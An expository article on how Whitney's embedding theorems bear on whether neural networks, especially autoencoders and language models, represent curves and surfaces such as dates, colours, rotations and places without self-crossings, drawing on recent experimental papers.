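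A generic map fails to be an immersion on a set of dimension 2*n* − 1 − *m*, found by counting a point and a tangent direction instead of a pair of values. It is therefore an immersion once *m* reaches 2*n*. For a curve mapped to a line, the dimension is 0, and the isolated points are folds. By a related rule in Whitney's 1936 paper, two different manifolds of dimensions *n* and *n*′ generically meet in a set of dimension *n* + *n*′ − *m*. In three dimensions, the curves for two different variables would generically not meet.

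### How the Whitney trick gains the last dimension

At *m* = 2*n*, small changes are no longer enough to remove every crossing, so Whitney had to move the manifold a long way. For example, a figure eight in the plane keeps its crossing under any small perturbation, even though the circle embeds in the plane as an ordinary circle.

The National Academy of Sciences' *Hassler Whitney* (2026), a memoir by the topologist John Morgan, outlines the method, now called the Whitney trick. The method starts with an embedding in 2*n* + 1 dimensions and projects it to 2*n*. The result is an immersion with isolated crossings, where two sheets of the manifold cut across each other. The trick removes these crossings in pairs of opposite sign. A crossing's sign depends on how its two sheets are oriented relative to each other. If a crossing has no partner, adding a small loop to the manifold nearby creates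 one with the required sign.

To remove a pair of crossings, *x* and *y*, we draw one arc from *x* to *y* along the first sheet and another back along the second. Together the arcs form a closed loop, which bounds a disc. We then push the first sheet across the disc, starting from its arc, until it has passed completely through the second sheet. In the plane, the sheets are like the edges of two overlapping strips of cloth. Where one edge bulges over the other, they cross twice, and pulling the bulge back removes both crossings.

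The push creates no new crossings as long as the disc touches the manifold only along its rim. A disc is two-dimensional. By the rule for two different manifolds, it generically misses an *n*-manifold in 2*n* dimensions if 2 + *n* < 2*n*, or *n* > 2. Curves (*n* = 1) and surfaces (*n* = 2) need separate arguments. Every closed curve is a circle, up to a smooth change of coordinates, so it fits in the plane. Direct constructions place every surface in four dimensions.

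So for a learned representation, 2*n* dimensions give a much weaker guarantee than 2*n* + 1. A map without crossings exists in 2*n* dimensions, but a network that has learned a map with a crossing may need a large change to remove it.

### Activations on a sphere

Transformers usually rescale the activation vector to a fixed length before a component reads it, a step called normalisation. The readout then receives a point on a sphere, which has dimension *m* − 1 if the activation space has dimension *m*. Whitney's 1936 theorem allows any manifold as the target, so the same dimension count applies with *m* − 1 in place of *m*. Crossings now have dimension 2*n* + 1 − *m*, and a generic map avoids them only if *m* ≥ 2*n* + 2, so a curve (*n* = 1) needs four coordinates instead of three.

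The extra coordinate is necessary because normalisation merges any two vectors that point the same way from the origin. Shift the lifted figure eight by 1 along its third axis:

φ(*t*) = (cos *t*, sin 2*t*, 1 + ε sin *t*), with 0 < ε < 1

The map sends *t* = π/2 to (0, 0, 1 + ε) and *t* = 3π/2 to (0, 0, 1 − ε). These are different points, but normalisation sends both to (0, 0, 1). The two strands cut across each other there, so a small change to the three coordinates only moves the crossing. Adding a fourth coordinate, δ sin *t* with δ ≠ 0, removes the crossing because the ratio of the fourth coordinate to the third determines sin *t*.

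An older form of the operation, layer normalisation, also subtracts the average of the vector's entries. This confines the vectors to a flat subspace with one dimension fewer and raises the requirement for a curve to five dimensions. Losing one or two dimensions hardly matters in a stream of 4,096, but it can determine whether a curve crosses itself in a toy network with only two or three.

### The true minimum for particular shapes

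Whitney's bounds hold for every manifold of a given dimension, so a particular shape often needs fewer dimensions. The last column of the table gives the number of dimensions at which a generic map is an embedding.

| Shape | *n* | Fewest dimensions for an immersion | Whitney's bound for immersions | Fewest dimensions for an embedding | Whitney's bound for embeddings | Generic maps embed from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
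| Interval | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Circle | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Sphere | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Torus | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Klein bottle | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Projective plane | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Rotations of a solid body | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The interval fits on a line. The other six shapes are compact and have no boundary, and no such *n*-manifold has an immersion in only *n* dimensions. Any one coordinate has a highest value, where its derivative vanishes in every direction. The other *n* − 1 coordinates cannot give the rank *n* that an immersion needs there. The circle therefore needs at least two dimensions, the surfaces three and the rotations four. The ordinary circle in the plane and the ordinary sphere and doughnut surface in space show that these numbers are enough for those three shapes.

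A Klein bottle is a tube whose ends are joined with one of them reversed, so it has no separate inside and outside. The familiar glass model is an immersion in three dimensions that crosses itself along a circle, which has dimension 1, as the rule 2*n* − *m* predicts. The Klein bottle can't be embedded in three dimensions, because a closed surface that doesn't cross itself in ordinary space always separates an inside from an outside. Adding a fourth coordinate that differs between the two sheets along the circle removes the crossing.

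The projective plane is the set of lines through the origin in ordinary space, so it describes the direction of a rod whose two ends look alike. It is also one-sided, which rules out an embedding in three dimensions. Boy's surface, which Werner Boy discovered in 1901, is an immersion there. For an embedding in four, represent a line by a unit vector (*x*, *y*, *z*) along it and use

(*xy*, *xz*, *y*² − *z*², 2*yz*)

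Reversing the vector changes none of the four entries. Conversely, the last two entries determine *y* and *z* up to a common sign, and the first two then determine *x* with the matching sign. If *y* and *z* are both zero, *x* is 1 or −1, and both values give the same line.

In 1985 Ralph Cohen improved Whitney's bound for immersions from 2*n* − 1 to 2*n* − α(*n*), where α(*n*) is the number of ones in *n* written in binary, as SPP 2026's *Immersions of manifolds into Euclidean space* (2020) recounts. A rotation of a solid body takes three numbers to specify, so *n* = 3. Three is 11 in binary, so 6 − 2 = 4 dimensions are enough to immerse the space of rotations.

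A rotation can be written as a 3 × 3 matrix whose first two columns determine the third, so six numbers are enough for an embedding, which matches Whitney's 2*n*. The two columns are unit vectors, so the six numbers lie on a sphere of radius √2. The rotations do not cover that sphere, so stereographic projection from a point they miss maps them into five dimensions without a crossing. Walter Hantzsche's theorem of 1938 rules out four dimensions. It implies that if a closed, orientable three-dimensional manifold embeds in four dimensions and has finitely many classes of loops, in the sense of homology, then the number of classes is a perfect square. The rotations have two classes, which is not a perfect square. Loops in one class can shrink to a point, and loops in the other, which are equivalent to one full turn, cannot.

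On a sphere of fixed radius, the minimum number of dimensions for an embedding rises by one for every shape in the table except the circle and the sphere, which are already spheres of fixed radius.

### Identifying *r* parameters with 2*r* + 1 experiments

The count of pairs against equations also shows how many experiments are enough to find the unknown constants in a system of differential equations, such as reaction rates in a cell. Sontag's *For differential equations with r parameters, 2r+1 experiments are enough for identification* proves that, for *r* unknown constants, 2*r* + 1 randomly chosen experiments distinguish any two sets of values that some experiment could distinguish. The measurements have to be exact, and the equations have to depend analytically on the constants and the inputs, meaning that convergent power series describe the dependence near each point.

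One of Sontag's examples is a cell that produces an enzyme and the messenger RNA for it. The five unknowns are the two starting concentrations, two degradation rates and an exponent that sets the strength of the feedback. An experimenter adds a chosen amount of a substance that neutralises the enzyme, waits for a chosen time and measures the RNA. Eleven random choices of amount and time are enough to identify all five unknowns.

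The proof repeats the argument for crossings, with experiments in place of coordinates. Specifying two sets of constants takes 2*r* numbers, and each experiment that fails to separate them gives one equation. If choosing an experiment takes *p* numbers, then all the combinations of *q* experiments and a pair they fail to separate form a set of dimension *qp* + 2*r* − *q*. For *q* = 2*r* + 1, this is one less than *qp*, the dimension of the space of all choices of *q* experiments, so almost every choice separates every pair.

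Easier tasks need fewer experiments. Checking whether the constants equal one particular set takes only *r* + 1, because only one of the two sets being compared can vary. Near most values of the constants, *r* well-chosen experiments are enough to tell neighbouring values apart. Sontag uses a figure eight to show that this isn't true near every value, because no single linear measurement separates all the values near the crossing.

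In general, 2*r* is too few. For *r* = 1, Sontag uses the curve (cos *t*, sin *t*, e^*t* sin 2*t*) for *t* > 0, which is the lifted figure eight with its coordinates reordered and one of them growing exponentially. The growth makes the secants point in every direction instead of 70% of them, so every projection of the curve to a plane has a crossing. No two linear measurements can therefore tell all the points of this curve apart, but almost any three can.

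### A trained map need not be generic

Sontag's result can fail if the response is smooth but not analytic. Suppose experiment *u* on a system with the constant *x* returns γ(*x* − *u*), where γ is smooth, non-zero for negative numbers and zero for all others. An experiment with *u* halfway between any two constants distinguishes them. But any finite set of experiments returns only zeros for every constant larger than the largest *u*, so it can't distinguish those constants from each other.

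Neural networks can behave in the same way. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common component, passes on a positive input and returns zero for a negative one. Imagine a simple network in which all the units of one layer receive clearly negative inputs while a variable *z* runs from 0.4 to 0.6. The layer then sends all these values to the same point, however many units it has, and a small change to the weights leaves the inputs negative and the point where it was. Whitney's theorem still supplies a small perturbation of the map that separates the values, but no small change to the weights produces it. A property can be generic among all smooth maps and still fail for a whole region of the maps that a given architecture can express. (In a transformer the residual stream carries a copy of the vector past each layer, so a flat stretch in one layer does not by itself erase the value.)

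Training also favours maps that help with the task. If the task depends only on *z*², keeping *z* and −*z* apart doesn't improve performance, so a network may map them to the same point or nearly the same point. The theorem implies that a crossing in 4,096 dimensions is extremely unlikely for a map picked at random, but it gives no probability for one found by training.

### Distances and linear readouts

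Parts of an embedding can come arbitrarily close together without crossing. Whitney's 1936 paper gives an example, an endless analytic curve in three dimensions that never crosses itself but passes arbitrarily close to every point of space. A curve over a compact range cannot do that, but the smallest gap between its strands may still be much less than the scatter.

Dimensions beyond 2*n* + 1 make near-crossings rarer, at least for random maps. Under the random perturbation *A* from before, two values at least some fixed distance apart may land within δ of each other. A grid fine enough to check every such pair has about δ^(−2*n*) pairs, and each lands within δ with a probability of about δ^*m*. The probability that any pair does is therefore at most a constant times δ^(*m* − 2*n*). For a curve, making δ ten times smaller divides this bound by 10 in three dimensions and by 1,000 in five.

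John Nash's embedding theorems of the 1950s do provide embeddings that preserve the length of every path along the surface, as when a sheet of paper is bent without stretching. Nash's general bound for a smooth embedding of a compact *n*-manifold is *n*(3*n* + 11)/2 dimensions, which is 17 for a surface, compared with four in Whitney's theorem. But a long path along the surface can still have ends that are close together in space, as in Kriegeskorte and Wei's hairpin. If the embedding needs only one continuous derivative, Nash's method can fit a closed surface into an arbitrarily small ball while preserving all path lengths. If the scatter stays the same size, near-crossings are unavoidable once the ball is small enough.

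An embedding also doesn't guarantee that a variable is easy to read. Dreisigmeyer notes that the map from the projected points back to the originals is generally nonlinear. For dates on a loop, no single linear readout can recover the day of the year, even from a perfect circle. Around the loop, the readout rises from its lowest value to its highest and comes back down, so it takes every value in between at least twice. Two linear readouts can locate a point on the circle, but turning them into a date takes a nonlinear step, such as computing an angle.

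## What happens when a network is given too few dimensions?

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. Its encoder compresses the input into a short list of numbers called the code, and its decoder rebuilds the input from the code alone. The layer that holds the code is the bottleneck, and its width is the ambient dimension *m* of the learned representation. Researchers choose this width. In experiments on artificial data, they also know the true variable, so they can check whether the encoder gives two different values of it the same code.

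Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the reconstruction error, usually the mean squared distance between input and output. The decoder returns only one output for each code, so if two different inputs share a code, it must get at least one of them wrong.

### A circle through one number

Suppose the inputs lie on a circle of radius 1 and the bottleneck holds a single number. Let *F*(*t*) be the code for the point at angle *t*, and compare the codes of opposite points:

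*D*(*t*) = *F*(*t*) − *F*(*t* + π)

After half a turn, the two points have swapped places, so *D*(*t* + π) = −*D*(*t*). Because *F* is continuous, *D* must be zero somewhere in between. At that angle, two opposite points *p* and −*p* have the same code, so the decoder returns the same output *q* for both. The points are 2 apart, so the distances from *q* to them add up to at least 2, and at least one is 1 or more.

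More layers or more training data cannot remove this error, because the argument uses only the continuity of the encoder. The bound is also the best possible, because a decoder that always returns the centre of the circle has an error of exactly 1 at every point.

### The reach and the general theorem

In *Why Do Autoencoders Work?*, Kvalheim and Sontag (2023) extended this result from circles to other shapes by replacing the radius with a quantity called the reach. The reach of a curve or surface *K* is the largest number *r* such that every point less than *r* away from *K* has a unique nearest point on *K*. The reach of a circle is its radius, because the centre is equally far from every point on the circle.

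The reach is small when a curve bends sharply or when two separate strands pass close together. It is never more than the radius of the tightest bend. If two strands come within a distance *d* of each other, the point midway between them has no unique nearest point on the curve, so the reach is at most *d*/2. A curve that crosses itself has reach 0.

Let *K* be a compact smooth *n*-manifold without boundary in the input space. Let *F* be any continuous encoder into *n* dimensions and *G* any continuous decoder. The theorem is that

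max over *x* in *K* of ‖*G*(*F*(*x*)) − *x*‖ ≥ reach of *K* > 0

The proof assumes that every error is smaller than the reach and derives a contradiction. Under this assumption, every point on the straight line from *x* to its reconstruction has a unique nearest point on *K*. Moving each *x* along its line and taking the nearest point on *K* continuously deforms the identity map of *K* into a map that passes through the bottleneck. If *K* is a circle, its image in the bottleneck is an interval, so the deformed map goes along the circle and back, making no net turns. This is a contradiction because the identity map makes one full turn, and a continuous deformation within the circle cannot change the number of turns. For other manifolds, Kvalheim and Sontag replace the number of turns with cohomology, an algebraic way of counting holes.

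By continuity, the error also exceeds half the reach over a whole patch of *K*, not just at one point.

### Why the average error can still be small

Yet autoencoders with narrow bottlenecks often work well in practice. Kvalheim and Sontag explain this with a second theorem. For any small ε and δ, some autoencoder with an *n*-dimensional bottleneck has an error below ε everywhere on *K* except a part whose length or area is less than δ. That part can exclude any finite set of training points.

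Such an autoencoder is easy to build on the circle. The encoder returns the angle over the first 99% of the circle, then decreases steadily to 0 over the last 1%. The decoder maps each angle back to its point on the circle. Reconstruction is perfect on the first 99%. Over the last 1%, the output moves backwards around the whole circle, and halfway through, it is opposite the input, an error of 2. But the mean squared error over the whole circle is only 0.02, compared with 1 for a decoder that always returns the centre.

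This encoder has two folds, and every value in the last 1% shares its code with a distant value. A low average error is therefore weak evidence that a representation has no crossings. A test on 100 random points would miss this stretch completely about 37% of the time. The stretch can be this short only because the code changes 99 times as fast there as elsewhere. If the network's output can change only at a limited rate, the first theorem sets a minimum size for the exceptional part.

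Kvalheim and Sontag also trained a network on two linked circles of radius 1 in three dimensions, with 500 points on each. The encoder and decoder each had three hidden layers of 128 units, and the bottleneck held one number. The trained network cut each circle open at one point and laid both out along a line. A second run on the same data cut them at different places and swapped their positions on the line.

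### Folding, cutting or adding a number

A network with only one number to represent a circular variable must therefore fold the circle or cut it. Sule, Mehta and Cameron (2025), in *Learning collective variables that preserve transition rates*, measured the error each option introduces in a simulation of butane. Butane is a chain of four carbon atoms, with ten hydrogen atoms attached, that twists around its middle bond. The twist angle θ is usually near 180° (the "anti" state) or near 60° or 300° (the two "gauche" states). The researchers computed how often the molecule passes from anti to gauche, first from the full simulation and then from simplified models that track only a summary of the atoms' positions.

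| What the model tracks | Effect on the circle of angles | Transitions per 100 picoseconds |
|---|---|---|
| cos θ | Folds it | 1.52 |
| θ | Cuts it at 0° | 1.41 |
| (sin θ, cos θ) | Embeds it | 1.19 |
| All 42 coordinates | None | 1.13 ± 0.08 |

The fold gives the worst estimate. It merges the two gauche states, because 60° and 300° have the same cosine. Its derivative also vanishes at 0° and 180°, so the simplified motion stalls there, which Sule and colleagues think adds to the error. Only the estimate from the model with two numbers falls within the uncertainty of the full simulation. But other things matter besides the number of dimensions, since a single angle the researchers learned from the data, also with a cut, gave 1.25.

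Extra dimensions cannot separate two values of a variable if the input is the same for both. When Sule and colleagues described the molecule only by the inner products of its carbon positions, they got a parabola along which cos θ varied. Twists of θ and −θ put the carbons in mirror-image positions, which have the same inner products. Including the hydrogens separated the two gauche states.

### How should a network represent a rotation?

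Engineers face the same choice when a network has to output the orientation of an object, such as a part that a robot must grasp. Rotations have intrinsic dimension 3 but need five dimensions for an embedding. *Quaternions*, a popular representation, use four numbers. A turn by an angle θ about an axis with unit vector *u* has the quaternion

*q* = (cos(θ/2), *u* sin(θ/2))

The quaternions *q* and −*q* describe the same rotation. One could give each rotation a single quaternion by keeping whichever of the two has a positive first entry. Turns of 179° and 181° about the same axis differ by only 2°, but their chosen quaternions point in almost opposite directions. The output of a network that produces these quaternions must therefore jump between two nearly identical inputs.

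*On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* (2018) made continuity a general criterion for choosing a representation. It showed that every representation of 3D rotations in four or fewer dimensions is discontinuous, including quaternions and Euler angles, which describe a rotation by three successive turns. Continuous representations exist in five and six dimensions. They performed better than the discontinuous ones in tests on a simple autoencoder, on estimating the rotation of 3D point clouds and on working out human poses.

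Later work proposed representations with still more numbers, but quaternions remained in use. *A Probabilistic Rotation Representation for Symmetric Shapes* (2023) described them as popular, and listed a nine-number representation and a ten-number one based on a symmetric 4 × 4 matrix. *On Representation of 3D Rotation in the Context of Deep Learning* (2024) still gave continuity as a reason for lower errors. Quaternions work well enough if the rotations in a task stay away from the jump. For example, the rotations of at most 170° form a solid ball, which fits in three dimensions.

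### Surfaces in three, four and five dimensions

The butane study also produced a surface that crosses itself. Sule and colleagues lined up the molecule's middle bond with a fixed axis and computed a diffusion map, which assigns coordinates to data points using the eigenvectors of a matrix of their similarities. In the first three coordinates, the points formed something like a sphere with handles, and slices through it showed that it crossed itself. When they plotted the slices with the fourth coordinate as the third axis, the crossings opened into separate loops, along which θ varied smoothly.

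The dimension count predicts this change for a generic surface, but this surface didn't need a fourth dimension. The researchers next trained an autoencoder with a penalty that pushed the gradients of its coordinates towards right angles, and it produced a cylinder in three dimensions with no crossings. The crossings in the diffusion map therefore came from a poor choice of three coordinates, not from having too few dimensions.

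A Klein bottle is a stricter test, because every map of it into three dimensions has crossings. In *Convergent autoencoder approximation of low bending and low distortion manifold embeddings*, Braunsmann, Rajković and colleagues (2024) rendered images of a bent tube turned through two angles. The tube's symmetry makes the set of images a Klein bottle. Their encoder had a 16-dimensional bottleneck and was trained with a two-part loss. The first part pushed the distance between the codes of two nearby images towards the true distance along the Klein bottle. The second penalised bending by pushing the code of the image midway between them towards the midpoint of their codes.

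Five principal components captured 99% of the variance of the codes with the bending penalty, compared with 11 without it. The loss doesn't prevent crossings, because both of its parts compare only nearby images. Braunsmann and colleagues point out that such a loss can't distinguish an immersion from an embedding. They checked for crossings by plotting the distance between codes against the true distance for random pairs of images, and found no distant pair with nearly the same code.

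The decoder may have helped prevent crossings, since it needs distinct codes to rebuild distinct images, but the researchers saw similar results when they trained the encoder separately. One would also expect no crossings in five dimensions, which is 2*n* + 1 for a surface. A random sample of pairs could miss a small crossing, but a generic map into five dimensions has none. In a similar experiment with images of a rotating toy cow, the encoder used six dimensions for the space of rotations, one more than an embedding needs.

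Teng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CHyLL*, used Whitney's bound of 2*n* to choose the width in advance. They studied hybrid systems, which move smoothly except for occasional jumps, such as the reversal of a ball's velocity when it hits the ground. Their encoder learns to give the states just before and just after a jump nearly the same code, which in effect glues them together. In two of the systems, the state moves across a square and re-enters at another edge when it leaves. Gluing the edges turns the square into a torus in one system and a Klein bottle in the other. The states have intrinsic dimension 2, so the encoder maps two numbers to four. The team trained the model on 800 simulated trajectories, tested it on 200 others, and repeated the training with three and eight dimensions. The table gives the mean squared prediction error, averaged over five runs.

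| System | 3 dimensions | 4 dimensions | 8 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klein bottle | 0.102 | 0.0237 | 0.0171 |
| Torus | 0.0436 | 0.0165 | 0.0067 |
| Bouncing ball | 0.845 | 0.271 | 0.195 |

Reducing the width from four dimensions to three multiplied the error by 4.3 for the Klein bottle, which cannot embed in three dimensions. Teng and colleagues cite this as support for Whitney's bound. But the error also rose by a factor of 2.6 for the torus, which does embed in three dimensions, so crossings can't be the whole explanation. Distortion is another likely cause. The loss also trains the encoder to scale all small distances equally. A square with its opposite edges glued can be mapped this way into four dimensions, as a product of two circles, but it can't be mapped this way smoothly into three. The existence of an embedding doesn't explain the further improvement at eight dimensions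 either.

The shape of the learned codes gives better evidence about crossings. Teng and colleagues applied persistent homology, which joins nearby points at increasing distances and records which loops and cavities last. In four dimensions, they found two independent loops and one cavity for the torus, and one loop and no cavity for the Klein bottle, as expected. If a surface met itself at a single point, it would have an extra loop, which leaves that point on one sheet and returns on the other. The counts are therefore some evidence against a crossing between distant parts of either surface.

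### Enough dimensions, but still a crossing

Even when the bottleneck is wide enough, training may not find an embedding. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Lipschitz Autoencoder With Injectivity Guarantee*, show this with a V-shaped curve. One number is enough to represent each point on it, because a V is a bent interval. They trained ordinary autoencoders with a one-number bottleneck on 20 points from the V, using hidden layers of 2, 16 or 256 units. The codes for the two arms overlapped in all three cases. With 200 points and 16 hidden units, the arms still overlapped and the reconstructed curve was distorted, so a lack of data was not the cause.

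The 20 training points can all have different codes even though the arms overlap, because points from one arm can fall between points from the other. To reconstruct them, the decoder has to jump back and forth between the arms as the code increases. Zhan and colleagues argue that training gets stuck when the decoder cannot make such sharp changes.

Getting out of this state is hard in one dimension. When the arms overlap, the codes for both ends of the V lie on the same side of the code for the corner, but a one-to-one code needs them on opposite sides. Training changes the codes in small steps, so the code for one end has to pass the code for the corner. At that moment the arm between them is folded onto itself, so the reconstruction probably gets worse before it gets better. With a second dimension, the arm could rotate about the corner without folding.

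Zhan and colleagues address this by penalizing pairs of distant points whose codes are too close together. Any embedding of a compact space keeps the codes of distant points at least some positive distance apart, and the penalty is meant to give the encoder the same property. But it covers only pairs of training points, so a low penalty doesn't prove that the encoder is one-to-one at points between the training points.

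They tested the new penalty on a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled into a spiral, with a rectangular hole cut out. Two dimensions are enough, because the sheet can be unrolled. An ordinary autoencoder with a two-number bottleneck had a mean squared error of 0.041, and on average only 52% of a point's nearest neighbours on the sheet remained among its nearest neighbours in the code. With the new penalty and a second one that limits how much the decoder stretches or shrinks small distances, the error fell to 0.00009 and the share rose to 96%.

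The two penalties correspond to the two parts of the definition of an embedding. The penalty on stretching constrains derivatives, so it can at most ensure an immersion, and it failed to unroll the sheet on its own. The penalty on close codes unrolled the sheet on its own, but with uneven spacing.

The difficulty also depended on how tightly the sheet was rolled. Zhan and colleagues compared three spirals, and the methods that constrain only derivatives failed to fully unroll the tightest but all succeeded on the loosest. A tight spiral has a small reach, so points far apart along the sheet lie close together in the input, and the encoder has to separate them.

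## Which curves and surfaces have been found in language models, and do they have room to avoid crossings?

Researchers have found curves in language models for dates, ages, letters and hues, and surfaces for places, stars and estimates of a distribution. By Whitney's theorem, three dimensions are generically enough for a curve to avoid crossing itself, and five are enough for a surface. The smallest language model in these studies, GPT-2 small, has 768 dimensions. That is plenty for a single variable, and dimensions become scarce only when one vector represents a great many variables.

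### Colours, years and dates

Modell and colleagues studied three variables. For two of them, colours and dates, they used an OpenAI model that turns a whole text into a single unit vector with 3,072 entries. The vectors for sentences about an object of a named colour formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel, from red through purple, blue, green, yellow and orange back to red. The vectors for the dates from "1st January" to "31st December" formed another loop. These vectors are the model's final output, so they are weaker evidence about what a language model carries from layer to layer.

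The researchers took representations of the years 1900 to 1999 from layer 7 of the language model GPT-2 small. To separate the year from the rest of the activation, they used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a long list of numbers, only a few of them non-zero. They kept the entries that Joshua Engels and colleagues had already linked to years. The resulting points formed an open curve that bends through at least three dimensions. The researchers then joined each point to its ten nearest neighbours and measured each year's distance from 1900 along this network. The order of these distances matched the calendar with a rank correlation above 0.99. A near-crossing between distant years would have created a shortcut in the network and probably disturbed that order.

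The intrinsic dimension *n* depends on which inputs the researchers choose. Modell and colleagues removed pale and very bright colours, which left mainly hue, so *n* is 1. Bhalla and colleagues let lightness vary too. At layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, they found colours on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it, so *n* is 2.

### The Manifold Probe

An ordinary linear probe predicts a quantity that the researcher fixes in advance, such as the year. The Manifold Probe, which Modell introduced, also searches for the functions of the year that the activations predict best. It has two stages:

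1. Find a function *f* of the value *z* and a linear readout *w*·*x* + *b* of the activation *x* that agree as closely as possible, by minimising the average of (*f*(*z*) − *w*·*x* − *b*)². The function must have mean 0 and variance 1, which rules out constants. Then look for another function, uncorrelated with those already found, and repeat.
2. For each function *f*ₖ, regress the activation vector on *f*ₖ(*z*). The slope is a vector *u*ₖ, the direction in which the activation moves as *f*ₖ increases.

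The estimated curve or surface is

φ(*z*) = *f*₁(*z*)*u*₁ + *f*₂(*z*)*u*₂ + … + *f*_d(*z*)*u*_d

The method relies on superposition and on *z* being independent of the rest of the input, which together make the average activation for each value of *z* equal to φ(*z*) plus a constant. The functions of *z* that a linear readout can predict are therefore the coordinates of the curve and their linear combinations. The number of uncorrelated functions among them is the span dimension.

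Modell applied the probe to layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, using 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020 and 17,381 places in the mainland United States. Each input was just a name, such as "Lake of the Ozarks". He fitted the probe on half the names and tested it on the other half. The function of time that the probe predicted best was almost the year itself. For places, three functions were much easier to predict than the rest.

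To see how much the activations encode, he kept adding functions until the test R² stayed below zero, which is worse than always guessing the mean. He plotted the scores for every layer but didn't give a total. To interpret the functions, he kept five of time and 32 of place, and rotated each set so that every function is close to zero for most times or places. The rotated time functions, with test R² between 0.34 and 0.44, roughly separate the decades. Many of the place functions each pick out a single state.

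Five and 32 are therefore chosen numbers. Counting the functions above zero would give a measurement, but it would probably be too low, because the test needs more examples to detect a weak function. Independence is also doubtful here because artists and genres belong to particular periods, and some of the functions may therefore reflect the genre instead of the year.

### Weekdays, months, letters and ages

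Wurgaft and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four months after January?" and averaged the layer 28 activations for each answer. Weekdays and months formed loops, and letters and ages formed open curves. The researchers reduced the activations to 64 principal components and then fitted splines through the averages. Because a spline of this kind lies in the smallest flat subspace that contains the averages, the weekday curve occupies at most six of the 64 dimensions and the month curve at most 11.

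The model's outputs trace matching curves. When the right answer is Friday, for example, most of the probability goes to Friday and much of the rest to Thursday and Saturday. Distances along the activation curve correlate with distances along the output curve at 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for letters and ages. The correlation is weaker for straight-line distances between activations, especially for ages (0.36).

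Interventions show that the curves affect the output. Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the activation with a series of points between two answers and measured how far the outputs were from those the model normally produces. For weekdays, the total deviation was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along a straight line. Over all four tasks, the deviation along the straight line was on average 2.8 times that along the curve. Modell added points from his release-date curve to activations in Llama 2 7B. This shifted the years the model gave, most strongly at layers 8 and 14 and not at all from layer 20 on.

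A related experiment shows that a curve can come close to itself even with many spare dimensions. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict video frames of a car in a valley. Its encoder turns each frame into 64 numbers. The car's position has intrinsic dimension 1, and a curve generically needs only 3 dimensions to avoid crossing itself, so this one had 61 to spare. Yet the network gave neighbouring activations to the wall on the left and the goal on the right, which are almost at opposite ends of the car's range. The straight-line distance between two activations had a correlation of only 0.06 with the distance along the output curve.

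### Surfaces for distributions, grids and the sky

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's prediction for the next one closely matched the distribution. A normal distribution has two parameters, mean and standard deviation, so the model's estimate has intrinsic dimension 2. At layer 14, varying the mean from 300 to 700 traced one curve, and varying the standard deviation from 20 to 200 traced another.

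The two curves do not determine the whole surface. If the two parameters were in superposition, we could predict the activation for any combination of them by starting where the curves meet and adding the displacement along each curve. Sarfati and colleagues tried this, and the predicted points clearly missed the measured averages. We therefore have to treat the mean and the standard deviation as one variable with *n* = 2 rather than as two separate curves.

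The model also uses the surface between the curves. When a list switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to settle. So the activation left the curve of constant spread and moved across the surface.

A model can form a surface for a variable that exists only in its prompt. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the points of a 5 × 5 grid or a 9 × 9 cylinder and showed a language model a random walk among them. The model's average representations of the words formed a sheet with the layout of the grid or cylinder. Steering along one direction of the grid sheet barely changed the position along the other.

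Berdnikov and Liokumovich predicted the position of each star or constellation in the sky with a regression fitted on all the others, using only the first four or eight principal components. In six of seven models, the regression explained up to 65–85% of the variance at the best layers, with median errors down to 12–21 degrees. A model could represent the sky as a flat chart instead of a sphere, but the chart would have to cut the sky somewhere and place stars on either side of the cut at opposite edges. The researchers tested for the coordinate that would jump at the cut and found no sign of it in the first eight components.

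### Where the shapes come from

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive many of these shapes from how often words appear near each other. They start with simple models such as word2vec, which give each word a single fixed vector. Let *P*ᵢ be the frequency of word *i*, and *P*ᵢⱼ the probability that *i* and *j* occur close together. Define

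*M*ᵢⱼ = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / (½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ))

The entry of *M* for two words is positive if they occur together more often than chance would predict. Training chooses word vectors whose dot products approximately match *M*. The principal components of these vectors are then the eigenvectors of *M*, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue.

Now suppose that *M* depends only on the interval between two words. January and February, for example, would be as strongly associated as November and December. For the twelve months, number them *j* = 0 to 11 and write *M*ᵢⱼ = *C*(*i* − *j*), where intervals wrap round at the end of the year and *C*(*d*) = *C*(−*d*). Multiply *M* by a cosine that completes *k* cycles a year, and substitute *j* = *i* − *d*:

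Σⱼ *C*(*i* − *j*) cos(2π*kj*/12) = Σ_d *C*(*d*) cos(2π*k*(*i* − *d*)/12) = λₖ cos(2π*ki*/12)

where λₖ = Σ_d *C*(*d*) cos(2π*kd*/12). The last step expands the cosine of a difference. The terms with sin(2π*kd*/12) cancel because *C* is the same for *d* and −*d*. The cosine is therefore an eigenvector, and the same calculation works for the sine. Month *j* gets the coordinates

√λₖ cos(2π*kj*/12) and √λₖ sin(2π*kj*/12)

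for each *k* from 1 to 5, up to a common factor, and one more coordinate for *k* = 6 that alternates between two values. These are Fourier modes, the waves of different frequencies that add up to any repeating pattern. There are 11 coordinates in all, the most that twelve points can need. Association fades smoothly as the interval grows, so the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues and come first.

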